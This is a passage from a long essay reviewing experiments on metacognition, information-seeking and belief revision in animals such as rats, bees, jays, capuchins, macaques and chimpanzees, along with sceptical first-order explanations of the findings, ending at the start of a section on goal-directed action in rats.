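*Metacognition in the Rat*, a sceptical blog post named after the study, points out that these payoffs gave the rats no reason to decline. A rat that guesses between two levers is right half the time, so with six pellets for a correct answer it averages three, the same as for declining. The five rats that Foote and Crystal set aside may therefore have understood the task. For the other three, the post puts the rates of declining at 15%, 70% and 45% for hard noises and 0%, 40% and 20% for easy ones.

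The rats' advantage on chosen tests over forced ones in this study also looks too large for selective declining to explain. According to the post, the rats were right about 75% of the time on hard noises when they could have declined and just under 50% of the time when they couldn't. This included a rat that declined only 15% of the hard noises. Even if that rat would have got 50 of every 100 right and declined 15 that it would have got wrong, it would have scored only 50 out of 85, or 59%. The rest of the gap may be chance, or the lack of an option to decline may have disturbed the rat on forced tests.

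Foote and Crystal later tried a design in which rats could hear the noise again before answering. If the rats monitored their own uncertainty, they should have asked for a repeat mainly when they were struggling, and so should have answered less accurately after repeats they chose than after repeats they had to hear. They did so on difficult noises, but other parts of the data did not fit metacognition. Foote and Crystal concluded that the results cast doubt on the earlier findings about rats.

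### Honeybees, capuchins and jays

Perry and Barron (2013), in *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices*, gave free-flying bees a visual task with a reward for the right choice and a punishment for the wrong one. Bees could leave without choosing. In the easy trials, according to Discover Magazine's *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices* (2013), the reward was clearly above or below a visual reference. Bees left more often on difficult trials, which raised their success rate, and they transferred this behavior to a new task. Perry and Barron judged the bees' performance comparable to that of primates in a similar experiment. But in their earlier conference report, *Honey bees avoiding decisions* (2012), only some of the bees behaved this way.

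A honeybee's brain has about a million neurons, so if bees really monitor their own uncertainty, metacognition needs very little general capability. If they don't, bees can produce much of the evidence for metacognition without having it, and the same might be true of monkeys. Perry and Barron left open whether the bees had merely learned to associate certain displays with bad outcomes. *What bees don't know can help them*, in The Conversation, answers sceptics by arguing that nobody knows which explanation is simpler for a brain. A bee that learns to avoid difficult displays must still tell them from easy ones, and computing uncertainty might be no more complex than that.

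Capuchin monkeys raise the opposite problem, since they are much more capable than bees but often do poorly. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) review the experiments in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*. Fujita tested two capuchins on memory for pictures. Both declined more often after long delays, but they also took many tests that they were likely to fail, and only one was more accurate on tests it chose than on tests it was forced to take. Beran and colleagues trained capuchins to sort boxes of dots as sparse or dense. The capuchins used a third response well when it meant "intermediate" and could earn a reward. Unlike macaques, they rarely used it when it only let them avoid the trial, even when errors brought a penalty.

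Capuchins may rarely decline tests because they are bad at monitoring themselves, or because they like taking risks. In this design, a monkey that knows its odds are poor and takes the test anyway behaves the same as one that doesn't know its odds. After Beran and colleagues changed the payoffs, capuchins declined unpromising trials more often, though still not very often, which is some evidence that they know more about their odds than their usual choices show.

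Watson's computer model suggests why species might differ. Each simulated animal gets 100 chances to attempt a task for a reward *R* or decline it for a guaranteed reward of 1. It estimates its probability of success, and animals with more metacognition make more accurate estimates. The animal then adds a fixed bias towards attempting or declining, and attempts the task if the result multiplied by *R* is greater than 1. Metacognition carries a penalty, and animals that earn more have more offspring. Watson found that metacognition evolved where the probability of success varied widely between attempts, and most strongly where success was rare but very rewarding. Where the probability hardly varied, the animals generally evolved a fixed bias and little metacognition.

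On this account, a species may monitor itself because of the kinds of gamble it faces, whatever its general capability. But the model has no variable for the simulated animals' general capability, so it cannot show whether greater capability would bring metacognition as a by-product.

In Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025), *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, seven jays watched an experimenter hide a favourite food under one of two red cups and then move the cups once in easy trials, or three or four times in difficult ones. A bird could lift one red cup or take its second-favourite food from under a blue cup. All seven birds chose the blue cup more often in difficult trials, but only three (Dolci, Jaylo and Poe) chose it more than half the time. When these three tried a red cup in difficult trials, they were right about 80% of the time, whereas the other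 four did no better than chance.

Loconsole and her colleagues see this as strong evidence that at least some jays monitor their uncertainty, arguing that a bird that was simply avoiding long shuffles would have performed at chance when it took the test. But a bird that was good at tracking the cups would perform well on whatever difficult trials it took, even if it avoided the others only because it disliked long shuffles. The blue cup was always available, so there were no forced trials to show whether the three birds were declining tests they would have failed. The scores also come from very few trials. Dolci's 83% matches 10 correct choices out of 12, and Jaylo's 82% matches 9 out of 11. Poe had no statistically reliable preference between the two foods, so it may have lost little by giving up the better one.

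According to Loconsole and colleagues, earlier studies of other birds found that pigeons, bantams and large-billed crows passed tests in which they judged an answer after giving it, but failed when they had to judge their chances beforehand.

### Passing without self-monitoring

A possible first-order explanation of the rat study is that the rats sorted the noises into short, medium and long, and learned to press one lever for short, press the other for long and decline for medium. They would then decline more often on the hard, medium-length noises, and would be less accurate on them when forced to choose because they would have to guess. They could do all this without knowing anything about their own uncertainty.

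In 2008 Smith and colleagues, who favour metacognition as the explanation for some of the animal evidence, published a model that requires even less learning. As Crystal describes it, each noise gives the animal an impression of its length, which varies somewhat even when the noise is the same. The tendency to answer "short" weakens exponentially as this impression gets further from the short noise the animal learned in training, and the tendency to answer "long" weakens in the same way with distance from the long noise. The tendency to decline is constant, because declining always brings some food. The animal makes whichever response is strongest.

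Suppose the shortest noise is at 1 on a scale and the longest is at 9. The strength of "short" is *e*^(−0.3 × distance from 1), the strength of "long" is the same function of the distance from 9, and declining has a constant strength of 0.35. If the animal's impression of a noise is 4, "short" has a strength of 0.41 and "long" 0.22, so the animal answers "short". If the impression is 5, both have a strength of 0.30, so the animal declines. If it is 6, the animal answers "long".

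Now suppose that the animal's impression of a noise's length is accurate 40% of the time, too short by one unit 20% of the time, too long by one unit 20%, too short by two units 10%, and too long by two units 10%. In 100 trials with a noise of length 4, which is short, the animal has an impression of 2, 3 or 4 on 70 trials, 5 on 20, and 6 on 10. If it has to answer, it gets the 70 right and guesses on the 20, getting half of them right, for a total of 80%. If it can decline, it declines those 20 and gets 70 of the remaining 80 right, or 87.5%.

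| True length of noise | Tests declined | Accuracy when forced | Accuracy when chosen | Chosen-forced advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 3 | 10% | 95% | 100% | 5 points |
| 4 (hard) | 20% | 80% | 87.5% | 7.5 points |

As the noises get harder to classify, the simulated animal declines more tests, and the gap between its accuracy on tests it chooses and on tests it is forced to take widens. The model produces both results without estimating how likely the animal is to be right.

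Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, argued that such low-level mechanisms could explain the data from every method then in use. For Hampton's monkeys, they replaced the two curves with a single memory trace that weakens exponentially over the delay. When the trace is weaker than the constant pull of the certain reward, the monkey declines the test. A trial with no picture leaves no trace, so the monkey declines then too.

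This version may no longer be a first-order explanation, because a monkey that declines when its memory trace is weak is responding to the state of its own memory. A defender would say that nothing in the model measures the trace. In the model, the trace produces a tendency to take the test, the certain reward produces a tendency to decline it, and the monkey acts on the stronger tendency.

The psychologist Mike Le Pelley reached a similar conclusion with simulations based on associative learning, in which an agent becomes more likely to repeat responses that were rewarded. A simple reinforcement-learning program of this type keeps an estimate *V* of the reward for each response in each situation. After each reward *r*, it updates the estimate to *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*), where *α* sets how fast it learns. Suppose a right answer earns six pellets and declining earns four. For noises that seem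 clearly short, the estimate for pressing the "short" lever approaches six. For noises that seem to be in the middle, the program is right half the time, so the estimate for pressing either lever approaches three. That is less than the four pellets for declining, so the program learns to decline. According to Crystal, Le Pelley's simulations reproduced the main patterns in the studies of rats and of Hampton's monkeys, among others.

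### Delayed rewards and new tasks

If animals learn which stimuli to avoid from the rewards that follow, concealing which answer earned which reward should prevent that learning. In 2006 Smith and colleagues withheld all rewards and penalties from macaques until the end of a block of trials and then delivered them out of order, and the macaques still declined selectively.

Crystal does not think this settles the matter. In the response-strength model, the strength of the decline response is the same for every stimulus, so an animal never has to learn which stimuli are associated with failure. It needs only the original training on short and long, or sparse and dense, stimuli. Le Pelley's simulations also reproduced results from a later experiment with delayed feedback.

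Transfer to new tasks is also stronger evidence against some first-order explanations than others. A monkey that had learned to decline medium-length noises would have no reason to decline when its memory for a picture was weak. So the immediate transfer that Kornell and colleagues found, and similar results in other macaques, count against habits tied to particular stimuli. They count less against a general preference for guaranteed food, which a monkey could bring to any task with a similar choice, and the same is true of the results in bees.

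The two camps disagree partly about which side bears the burden of proof. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, held that associative mechanisms explain some of the important results poorly. Beran (2019) recounts that they had already accepted that such mechanisms might account for early results. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that simple associative learning cannot fully explain the primate evidence. Crystal replies that asserting a consensus does not resolve the controversy. He thinks researchers should develop models of metacognition as explicit as the rival models, then look for an experiment on which the two make different predictions.

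Crystal is right that an experiment can't distinguish between the two kinds of model if both predict its result. But a model that can reproduce the data might still be wrong about monkeys, especially if it has to be changed for each task. So the most useful experiments separate the monkey's confidence from whatever makes it answer.

### Judgements before and after the test

Some of the results might come from response competition. If the test pictures and the opt-out icon are on the screen together, a monkey that remembers the right picture would reach for it at once. One that has forgotten would have no strong urge to touch any of the pictures, so it would touch the icon instead, without noticing that it has forgotten.

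This can't happen if the monkey has to judge its chances before the pictures appear, as in Hampton's experiment, or after it has already answered, as in the betting task. Subias and colleagues cite several studies in which macaques pass both kinds of test. In one, by Morgan and colleagues, monkeys bet before the test in some trials and after it in others, and their bets followed their accuracy in both cases. Crystal and Foote's memory trace could still explain choices made before a test. It is less clear how their model would explain bets made afterwards, because by then the competition between taking and declining the test is over. The monkey would have to retain some information from when it answered and use it to bet. Le Pelley's agents might do this by learning that answers that come quickly or easily tend to be rewarded.

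Chimpanzees have passed a test of this kind without learning to use betting icons. In an experiment by Beran and colleagues, a correct answer on a computer sent food to a dispenser elsewhere, and the chimpanzee had to reach the dispenser in time or lose the food. The chimpanzees were more likely to set off before getting any feedback when they had answered correctly. Capuchins did the same in a similar experiment, though less precisely.

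For other apes, the timing of the choice matters a great deal. Two studies offered orangutans and gorillas a safe cup of food instead of a memory test. The animals tended to take the safe cup when they had not seen where the better food was. When they had to choose before the test, only one animal in each study still avoided the tests it was likely to fail. Response competition could explain why the others succeeded when they did not have to choose in advance.

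Subias and colleagues describe an experiment by Brown and colleagues in which macaques judged less accurately whether to take a test if they had to decide before the test pictures appeared. Seeing the pictures apparently helps, perhaps because one looks familiar. That leaves a smaller role for monitoring memory itself, although Hampton (2019) still holds that some of what monkeys do in these experiments depends on introspection.

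### Confidence and the prefrontal cortex

Brain experiments can test the idea that one quantity, such as the strength of a memory, determines both what a monkey answers and how confident it acts. If so, it should be hard to impair the monkey's confidence judgements without also impairing the accuracy of its answers.

Several groups have disrupted monkeys' ability to judge their own memories. In experiments that Subias and colleagues review, Miyamoto and colleagues did this by temporarily shutting down particular regions of the frontal cortex in macaques, which still remembered as well as before. Disrupting the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the upper side of the front of the brain, had a similar effect on confidence in both memory and perception. Giving monkeys a second task to keep in mind also had a similar effect, which would be surprising if opting out were a simple habit.

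If the disruption changed the constant pull of the safe option, as a supporter of the response-strength model could suggest, a monkey should choose that option too often or too seldom, but its choices should still follow the strength of its memory. To explain why the choices followed accuracy less closely, the model would need noise where the memory competes with the safe option, which would be close to adding a separate process that reads the memory.

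Another result makes it less likely that the monkeys were just watching their own behaviour. People are often less confident after a slow answer, and monkeys might use the same clue. Cai and colleagues found that their monkeys relied on reaction time in this way only when the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was disrupted. The monkeys seem to have normally used some internal signal and fallen back on reaction time when they lost it. Washburn and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disturb a monkey's memory directly, and the monkey still used the opt-out response appropriately, although it could not have learned from the screen which memories the pulses had damaged.

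Monkeys can misjudge their own accuracy in the way that people do. Ferrigno and colleagues gave macaques a matching task with high-contrast and low-contrast images. Contrast changed how confidently the monkeys bet but not how often they were right, so confidence can vary independently of accuracy in a healthy brain. Some of the monkeys' confidence therefore came from how the images looked. Sceptics might call this a learned cue, but people also rely on a cue when they trust a memory because it comes to mind easily, and psychologists don't deny that people have metacognition.

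### Estimates of risk

The philosopher Peter Carruthers rejects the metacognitive interpretation for a different reason. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, he endorses the criticism of associative explanations of the primate data. In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) argue instead that animals decline tests because of first-order estimates of risk. They similarly attribute animals' search for information to a motivation like curiosity.

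A monkey may decline a memory test without representing its memory as weak. The weak memory may lower its expectation of food and make it uneasy, so that it prefers the certain reward. Similarly, a walker who steps onto a frozen pond, hears it creak and turns back has estimated a risk by thinking about the ice, and doesn't need to think about her own mind. The psychologist Josef Perner distinguishes between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. An uncertain animal may act differently from a certain one without knowing that it is uncertain.

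Most of the replies to the associative models don't rule out this account, because an animal can estimate a risk before or after a test, in a familiar or new task, and with or without immediate rewards. The brain experiments suggest that confidence depends on a mechanism separate from the memory itself, but they don't show whether it represents a memory or the likelihood of food. Watson also says that his model would probably give the same results if the animals were estimating the size of the reward instead of their chance of success.

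But the walker can judge the risk by looking at the ice. In Hampton's experiment, two trials with equal delays could look exactly the same from outside and differ only in whether the monkey still remembered the picture. A monkey that estimates the risk correctly in that case must be sensitive to the condition of its own memory, however it represents what it detects. Carruthers and Williams can accept this and still deny that the monkey has any thought about its memory, so the remaining disagreement is largely about what metacognition requires.

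### Procedural and declarative metacognition

Many researchers now distinguish two kinds of metacognition. Declarative metacognition requires concepts of mental states. A person who thinks "I have forgotten her name" applies the concept of forgetting to herself, and could apply it to someone else. Procedural metacognition requires only signals, such as a feeling of knowing or doubt, and a tendency to act on them. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* gives the example of a rule to seek more information when something is hard to remember. An animal can follow this rule even if it cannot state it and has no concept of memory.

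On the usual view, both kinds must depend on private cues, which only the animal itself can detect. A long delay is a public cue, because anyone can observe it. Allritz and colleagues found a borderline case in three chimpanzees, whose hands wavered more between the options on a touchscreen as the task got harder. An observer can see the wavering, but the chimpanzee also produces and feels it. Some researchers would count it as metacognition if a chimpanzee used the wavering to decide which tests to skip, but the chimpanzees in this experiment could not skip any.

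The best evidence for procedural metacognition comes from rhesus macaques, because they have passed many kinds of test and because of the brain experiments. The evidence for chimpanzees is good but comes from fewer studies of this kind. Rats, bees and jays have passed only tests that simpler explanations could also account for. No opt-out experiment has shown declarative metacognition in any animal, and it is hard to see how one could, because an animal that only acts on a feeling of doubt would decline the same tests as one that also thinks "I am in doubt".

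Even an animal that clearly passes one of these tests has shown only a narrow ability. Subias and colleagues report that macaques' confidence judgements were more consistent within memory tasks and within perception tasks than between the two, so monkeys may not have one general ability to monitor their own minds. If monitoring memories and monitoring perceptions are partly separate abilities, monitoring desires may be separate too.

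The opt-out design also depends on the animal's goals staying the same. Loconsole and colleagues had to find out which foods their jays liked best before they could interpret choosing the blue cup as caution. If a jay had stopped liking waxworms halfway through the experiment, it would have started taking the cheese, and an observer might have mistaken its change of taste for doubt about where the worm was.

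## Experiments on seeking information and weighing evidence

An animal that lacks an answer can sometimes look for it instead of declining the test. Most animals search for food anyway, so researchers can study this behavior with little training. That leaves less room for the learned associations that complicate the opt-out experiments.

### The tubes task

Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter introduced the tubes task in 2001 and gave it to chimpanzees, orangutans and young children. An experimenter puts a prize in one of two opaque tubes, sometimes in full view and sometimes behind a screen. The subject wins the prize only if it touches the right tube first, but it may bend down and look into the tubes before it chooses. As Marsh (2019) recounts in *The Information-Seeking Paradigm*, both the apes and the children looked more often when they had not seen the experimenter hide the prize.

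*Do apes know that they could be wrong?* (Call, 2010) gives two reasons to doubt that a hungry ape just searches until it sees food and then takes it. Apes that had looked only into the empty tube sometimes chose the other one without checking it, on 17% to 34% of trials depending on the species. Apes also looked into the tubes on about 35% of the trials in which they had watched the hiding, although the delay was too short for them to have forgotten it. Call compares these extra looks to his own habit of checking before a flight that his passport is still in his bag, even though he remembers packing it. He is less likely to check for a train ticket, which is easier to replace.

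Call tested 26 apes from all four great ape species to see whether their looking varied in the same way. They looked more after a longer delay and when the food was better. They looked less when he angled the tubes so that the apes had to lean sideways and strain to see in. He also shook the tubes so that the food rattled. With the angled tubes, apes that had previously shown they could find food by sound looked less after the rattle than apes that had not. With the straight tubes, the two groups did not reliably differ.

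A simple calculation fits most of these results. Let *p* be the ape's chance of choosing correctly without looking, *V* the value of the food and *c* the effort of looking, measured in the same units as *V*. If looking guarantees the right choice, the ape's expected gain from looking is (1 − *p*)*V* − *c*. Suppose *p* is 0.95 when the ape has watched the hiding and 0.5 when it has not. The gain is then 0.05*V* − *c* if it has watched and 0.5*V* − *c* if it has not. Looking is worthwhile in both cases if *c* is 0.03*V*, but only when the ape has not watched if *c* is 0.2*V*. A longer delay lowers *p* and better food raises *V*, so either can make an extra look worthwhile.

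Subias and colleagues report the pattern this predicts. When looking takes more effort, apes and macaques look less often if they saw the item being hidden, but keep looking if they did not. A fixed search habit would not produce this, because extra effort should then reduce both kinds of looking equally or not at all. Capuchins reduce both, perhaps because they do not distinguish the two situations well, or because they find looking so tiresome that they would rather guess.

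The results also count against response competition, the idea that an animal looks only because it has no strong urge to reach. Better food should strengthen that urge and reduce looking, but apes looked more when the food was better. Subias and colleagues caution that apes might look more because they enjoy the sight of good food. Enjoyment could explain some of the extra looks, but it would not on its own explain why apes look so much less when they have seen the food being hidden.

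Effort also affected when the three chimpanzees in Perdue, Evans and Beran (2018), *Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information by using tools*, sought information. They could use a plastic pipe to lift the lids of five containers before pointing to the one they wanted. When the experimenters handed them the pipe on every trial, they often used it to reopen the container where they had just seen a marshmallow. Later, they could either point at once or reach about a metre to the side for the pipe. With practice, all three came to take the pipe mainly when the experimenter had shown them an empty container. In the last experiment, the containers held foods of different quality. The chimpanzees took the pipe when they had seen only the worse food, so they were not just pointing to any food they had seen.

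### Monkeys, birds and dogs

Rhesus macaques also look first when they have not seen where the food went, and reach straight for it when they have. But they tend to keep looking even when they could work out where the food is, for instance when only one container is opaque. Marsh notes that monkeys can make such inferences in other tests, and asks whether monkeys know what they have seen while apes also know what they have inferred. The difference might instead come from the tests. According to Subias and colleagues, macaques usually had three or four places to keep track of, and gorillas with four tubes also failed to stop looking early.

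*Investigating information seeking in ravens (Corvus corax)* (Lambert and Osvath, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which western scrub-jays looked more when they had not watched the food being hidden, after a delay, and when someone had visibly moved the food to another tube. In the paper's own experiment, five ravens looked into at least one of three tubes on 95% of trials, whether or not they had watched the food being hidden. When they had watched, they tended to look once, into the right tube, so they were not searching blindly.

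Looking took the ravens little effort, and they may have had good reason to check. Ravens steal one another's hidden food, and they sometimes only pretend to hide food when watched. A raven that sees food go into a hole may therefore find the hole empty. If ravens expect this, their *p* is lower than a human experimenter would assume, and their constant checking does not show that they are bad at monitoring their own knowledge.

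Roberts, McMillan and colleagues (2012), in *Information Seeking in Animals*, found that pigeons, rats and dogs do not readily look for information before choosing, whereas primates do. Belger and Bräuer (2018), in *Metacognition in dogs*, suspected that training had made dogs in earlier studies choose automatically. They hid food or a favourite toy behind one of two V-shaped fences, each with a two-centimetre gap through which a dog could look or sniff before walking round. The 48 pet dogs checked the gap more often when a curtain had blocked their view of the hiding. When they checked on those trials, though, they chose correctly only 68% of the time. In a second experiment with 24 other dogs, the figure was 60%, not reliably better than guessing. The dogs may have used the information badly, or the narrow gap may have given them little.

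Capuchins have sometimes looked into bent tubes that could not show them the food. In *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, Jordan, Allritz and colleagues (2025) tested whether capuchins knew what information they were missing by giving them two ways to look. Each of three cups had an upper and a lower compartment. One cup had food in both, and the other two had food in only one. A monkey could stand up to see into the top or crouch to see into the bottom through a clear shelf. If it had already watched the experimenter fill the bottom compartments, it needed to look only from above.

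The nine capuchins peeked more when the cups were opaque than when they were transparent. However, they did not match the direction of their peeks to the missing information, even in a follow-up where they could not peek until the experimenter had finished filling the cups. In another experiment, sixteen capuchins had to find the one cup that both held food and had no lid. They could see the lids by peeking from above and the food by peeking from below. Again they peeked more when they could not see the cups, but not in the direction the problem required. Those that peeked appropriately chose correctly on 38% of trials and the others on 34%, which is not a reliable difference.

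Jordan and colleagues conclude that capuchins can detect that they lack information without knowing which information they lack, but there are other possible explanations. The monkeys chose correctly on only 61% to 68% of trials even with the cups in plain view, so some may not have understood the task well or cared much about the answer. They also always had up to eight sessions with the transparent cups before a single session with the hidden ones, so some of the extra peeking could have been interest in something new.

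### Curiosity about the world

Carruthers and Williams think that an ape can look into a tube for food without realising that it does not know where the food is. In their account, curiosity is a motivating state whose content is a question about the world, such as "where is the food?". A bird that cannot recall where it stored its nuts starts to wonder where there is food, and goes out to forage. The failure of its memory triggers the question, but the bird does not have to think about its memory.

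Carruthers and Williams point out that babies also explore what surprises them. A ten-month-old who has seen an object apparently pass through a solid wall will bang it on a surface when given the chance, and one who has seen it hang in the air will drop it repeatedly. Carruthers and Williams note that nobody has claimed that babies this young are capable of metacognition, and they think that questions about the object explain the behaviour well enough.

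Curiosity can also explain why apes look needlessly less often when looking takes effort. Carruthers and Williams say that curiosity competes with other motives, so an ape might make the effort to look when its curiosity is strong but not when it is weak. Their account has more trouble explaining the extra looks. It says that curiosity normally lasts until the animal acquires a belief that answers its question. An ape that has just watched food go into the left tube has such a belief, yet it sometimes checks, and it checks more after a delay. Carruthers and Williams could say that a belief can settle a question more or less firmly, or that the ape estimates the risk of finding the tube empty. Both explanations require the ape to respond to how good its own information is.

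This brings their account close to procedural metacognition. Proust (2019) argues that agents can pursue information and monitor their progress without representing their mental states as mental states. Carruthers has since moved in this direction. He and Williams wrote *Model-free metacognition* (2022), and he now thinks something of this kind guides animal curiosity. "Model-free" here roughly means that the monitoring does not depend on a model of how minds work.

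In their earlier paper, Carruthers and Williams proposed testing people on both information-seeking and explicit judgements of confidence. If the two draw on the same ability, people who are good at one should tend to be good at the other. Nicholson and colleagues had already compared explicit judgements with an opt-out task like those used with monkeys, and found almost no correlation. Autistic adults did as well as other adults on the opt-out task but worse on the explicit judgements. Carruthers and Williams accept that there could be two separate kinds of metacognition. If there are, finding more of the animal kind in more capable species would be weak evidence about the explicit kind, which people seem to use when they question their goals.

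Pigeons and monkeys will accept less food to learn a few seconds earlier whether any is coming, even though they can't use the information. This may be a case of a means becoming an end, since information usually helps an animal get other things and here the animal may want it for its own sake. Roberts and colleagues suggest that pigeons, rats and dogs choose informative options because of sign-tracking, in which an animal is drawn to a signal it associates with food. Under either explanation, the animal has not judged that information is worth wanting.

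### Weak and strong evidence

The tubes task tests what an animal does when it has too little information, while Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues tested what chimpanzees do when clues conflict (*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, 2025). They ran the experiments at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. An experimenter hid food in one of two places, gave the chimpanzee a clue favouring one place and let it choose, then gave a clue favouring the other and let it choose again. According to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*, the sound of food in a shaken box was a weak clue and a direct view of the food was a strong one.

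Schleihauf and colleagues compared the chimpanzees' choices with a formal model of rational belief revision. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, shows what such a model predicts. Suppose the food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, a rattle triples the odds for its side, and a glimpse of food multiplies them by twenty. A chimpanzee that glimpses food on the left and then hears a rattle on the right should favour the left by 20 to 3, or about 87%, and stay with its choice. If it hears the rattle on the left and then glimpses food on the right, it should favour the right by the same odds and switch. An animal that always trusted the latest clue would switch in both cases, and one that never changed its mind would stay in both.

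The chimpanzees kept their first choice when the new evidence was weaker and switched when it was stronger. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* reports that they almost always chose the box that the rational model predicted. The team's 2026 conference abstract, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, reports that in two such experiments with 15 chimpanzees, the animals were much more likely to switch when the weak clue came first (χ² = 14.03 and 20.52, *p* < 0.001 in each). If the order had made no difference, results at least this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

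However, a chimpanzee could do this without thinking about evidence. A glimpse of food might attract it to a box more strongly than a rattle does, much as an animal in the response-strength model of opting out makes whichever response is strongest.

The paper's comparison of redundant and new evidence addresses part of this problem. Hearing the same piece of food rattle twice gives no more reason to choose a box than hearing it once. An animal that grew more excited with every noise would respond to the repetition, whereas one that weighed evidence would respond only to new evidence. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees explicitly represented the evidence and weighed it.

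### Reflective responsiveness and undermining defeaters

Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, distinguish unreflective from reflective responses to evidence. A gazelle that sees no predators at a waterhole takes the place to be safe, but changes its mind and runs when it hears a rustle in the bushes. This response is unreflective because the gazelle does not consider whether rustles are good evidence of predators. A reflective response involves identifying something as evidence and assessing that evidence in thought. A man does both when he says he expects a rail strike to be called off because the radio reported a deal.

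The man shows this by giving his reasons, which animals cannot do, so Melis and Monsó propose a test that does not need language. The rustle is an overriding defeater, meaning evidence that a belief is false. An undermining defeater weakens the support for a belief without supporting any alternative. If the man learns that the radio station broadcast an old recording by mistake, he loses his reason to expect a deal but gains no reason to expect a strike. Melis and Monsó argue that to respond properly he has to think about the report as evidence and judge that it may be misleading.

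Merely learning to ignore an unreliable source does not meet Melis and Monsó's standard, because an animal that keeps finding nothing where a person points may give up out of frustration. They would be more impressed if the animal distrusted the person at once in a new situation. They see something close to this in vervet monkeys. After hidden speakers played many recorded false alarms of one type from the same monkey, other vervets also paid less attention to her alarms of another type with a similar meaning, though they did not ignore those alarms altogether from the start.

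In 2023, Melis and Monsó knew of no published experiment that had set out to test animals with undermining defeaters. Schleihauf and colleagues then ran one, which ScienceAlert describes as the fifth experiment in their paper. It appears to be the third experiment in the conference abstract, which gives the details. Each of 22 chimpanzees saw what looked like food through blurry glass, or heard something rattle, and chose that location. In the visual version, the experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or a fully transparent screen. The picture meant that the chimpanzee might not have seen real food, while the transparent screen gave it no reason to doubt what it had seen. In the sound version, the experimenter revealed either a stone, which could have made the rattle, or a leaf, which could not.

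The chimpanzees switched to the other location more often after the picture or the stone than after the transparent screen or the leaf (χ² = 16.27, *p* < 0.001). The effect did not differ detectably between sight and sound. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that it is very hard to explain this behaviour "without appealing to some notion of reflection". Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal cognition and did not take part, agreed that the chimpanzees were reflecting but left open what form their thoughts might take.

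If the chimpanzees had switched because they saw something other than food, the leaf should have had the same effect as the stone. It didn't, so they must have connected the stone with the noise.

But a sceptic in the tradition of Carruthers and Williams could say that this connection is a thought about stones and noises, not about evidence. Suppose food is equally likely to be in either box, and one box in ten contains a stone, whether or not it contains food. Both food and stones always rattle when the experimenter shakes the box. After a rattle, the probability that the box contains food is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. The stone would have made the box rattle with or without food, so once it appears, the probability falls back to 50%. Even a weak clue favouring the other box then justifies switching.

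Statisticians call this explaining away. A program that represented only food, stones and noises could do the whole calculation without representing anything as a reason. Melis and Monsó could answer that treating the rattle as no longer informative is the same thing as assessing it as evidence. But their argument requires the animal to think about the quality of its evidence, and the program never does that. The experiment is good evidence that chimpanzees keep track of what caused a clue and can change their minds when they discover a different cause, but it is weaker evidence that they think about their reasons.

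### Responding to a partner

People often reconsider a belief because someone disagrees with them. Schleihauf suggested to Scientific American that humans are special because they give and ask for reasons. In an earlier experiment that Subias and colleagues describe, children looked again after a partner pointed to a different box from the one they had chosen, but chimpanzees did not.

The conference abstract reports another experiment on this, with 22 chimpanzees, which seems to be separate from the five experiments in the *Science* paper. Each chimpanzee made a choice with or without evidence. A competitor then made the opposite choice, also with or without evidence. The first chimpanzee could tell whether the competitor had evidence, even when it could not see what that evidence was. Chimpanzees changed their choice more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence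 than in the reverse case.

This result is much weaker than the others (*z* = 2.02, *p* = 0.043). The comparison also changes both the chimpanzee's own evidence and the competitor's. A chimpanzee with no evidence of its own has little reason to stick to its first choice, so it might switch more often even if it ignored what the competitor knew. A fairer test of the competitor's influence would hold the chimpanzee's own evidence constant and vary only the competitor's.

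### Changing a belief and changing a want

Even on the most generous reading, the chimpanzees revised only their beliefs about where the food was. They went to the other box because they wanted the food just as much after the stone appeared as before, so they changed their means of getting it but kept the same goal.

The same kind of discovery could remove an instrumental goal. If a chimpanzee collects tokens to exchange for grapes and then finds that the machine no longer accepts them, it has lost its reason to collect tokens and might stop. Its desire for grapes is different because it does not depend on a clue that could turn out to be misleading.

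## Experiments on changing what an animal works for

Nothing a chimpanzee learns about stones or screens will make it stop wanting grapes, but getting sick after eating some might. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have used changes of this kind to test whether an animal works for a reward because it wants the reward, or only because the same work has been rewarded before. In outcome devaluation, they make the reward less attractive and then see whether the animal works less for it before that work has produced the reward again.

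### The lever and the spoiled pellets

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind free when they were not pressing. Then, away from the lever, they let the rats eat the pellets and injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill after one kind. For some rats this was the kind they had worked for, and for others it was the free kind. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it produced no food. Rats that had been made ill after the pellets they used to earn pressed less than rats that had been made ill after the free ones.

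The lever delivered no pellets during the test, so a rat couldn't have learned then that pressing now led to something disgusting. General sickness or fear of the apparatus can't explain the result either, because the rats in both groups had been ill. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned at different times: that pressing produced those pellets, and that it no longer liked them.

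Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it passes this kind of test. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, the action must reflect knowledge of what it brings about, and the animal must want that result at the moment of choice. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* adds that the knowledge, the desire and the ability to combine them can each fail separately. To test the knowledge, experimenters can deliver pellets just as often when the rat leaves the lever alone. A rat that knows what its pressing causes should then press less, because pressing no longer gains it anything. A rat can meet both conditions and still be a wanton in Frankfurt's sense, since neither requires it to care which of its desires moves it to act.

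### Stored values and habits

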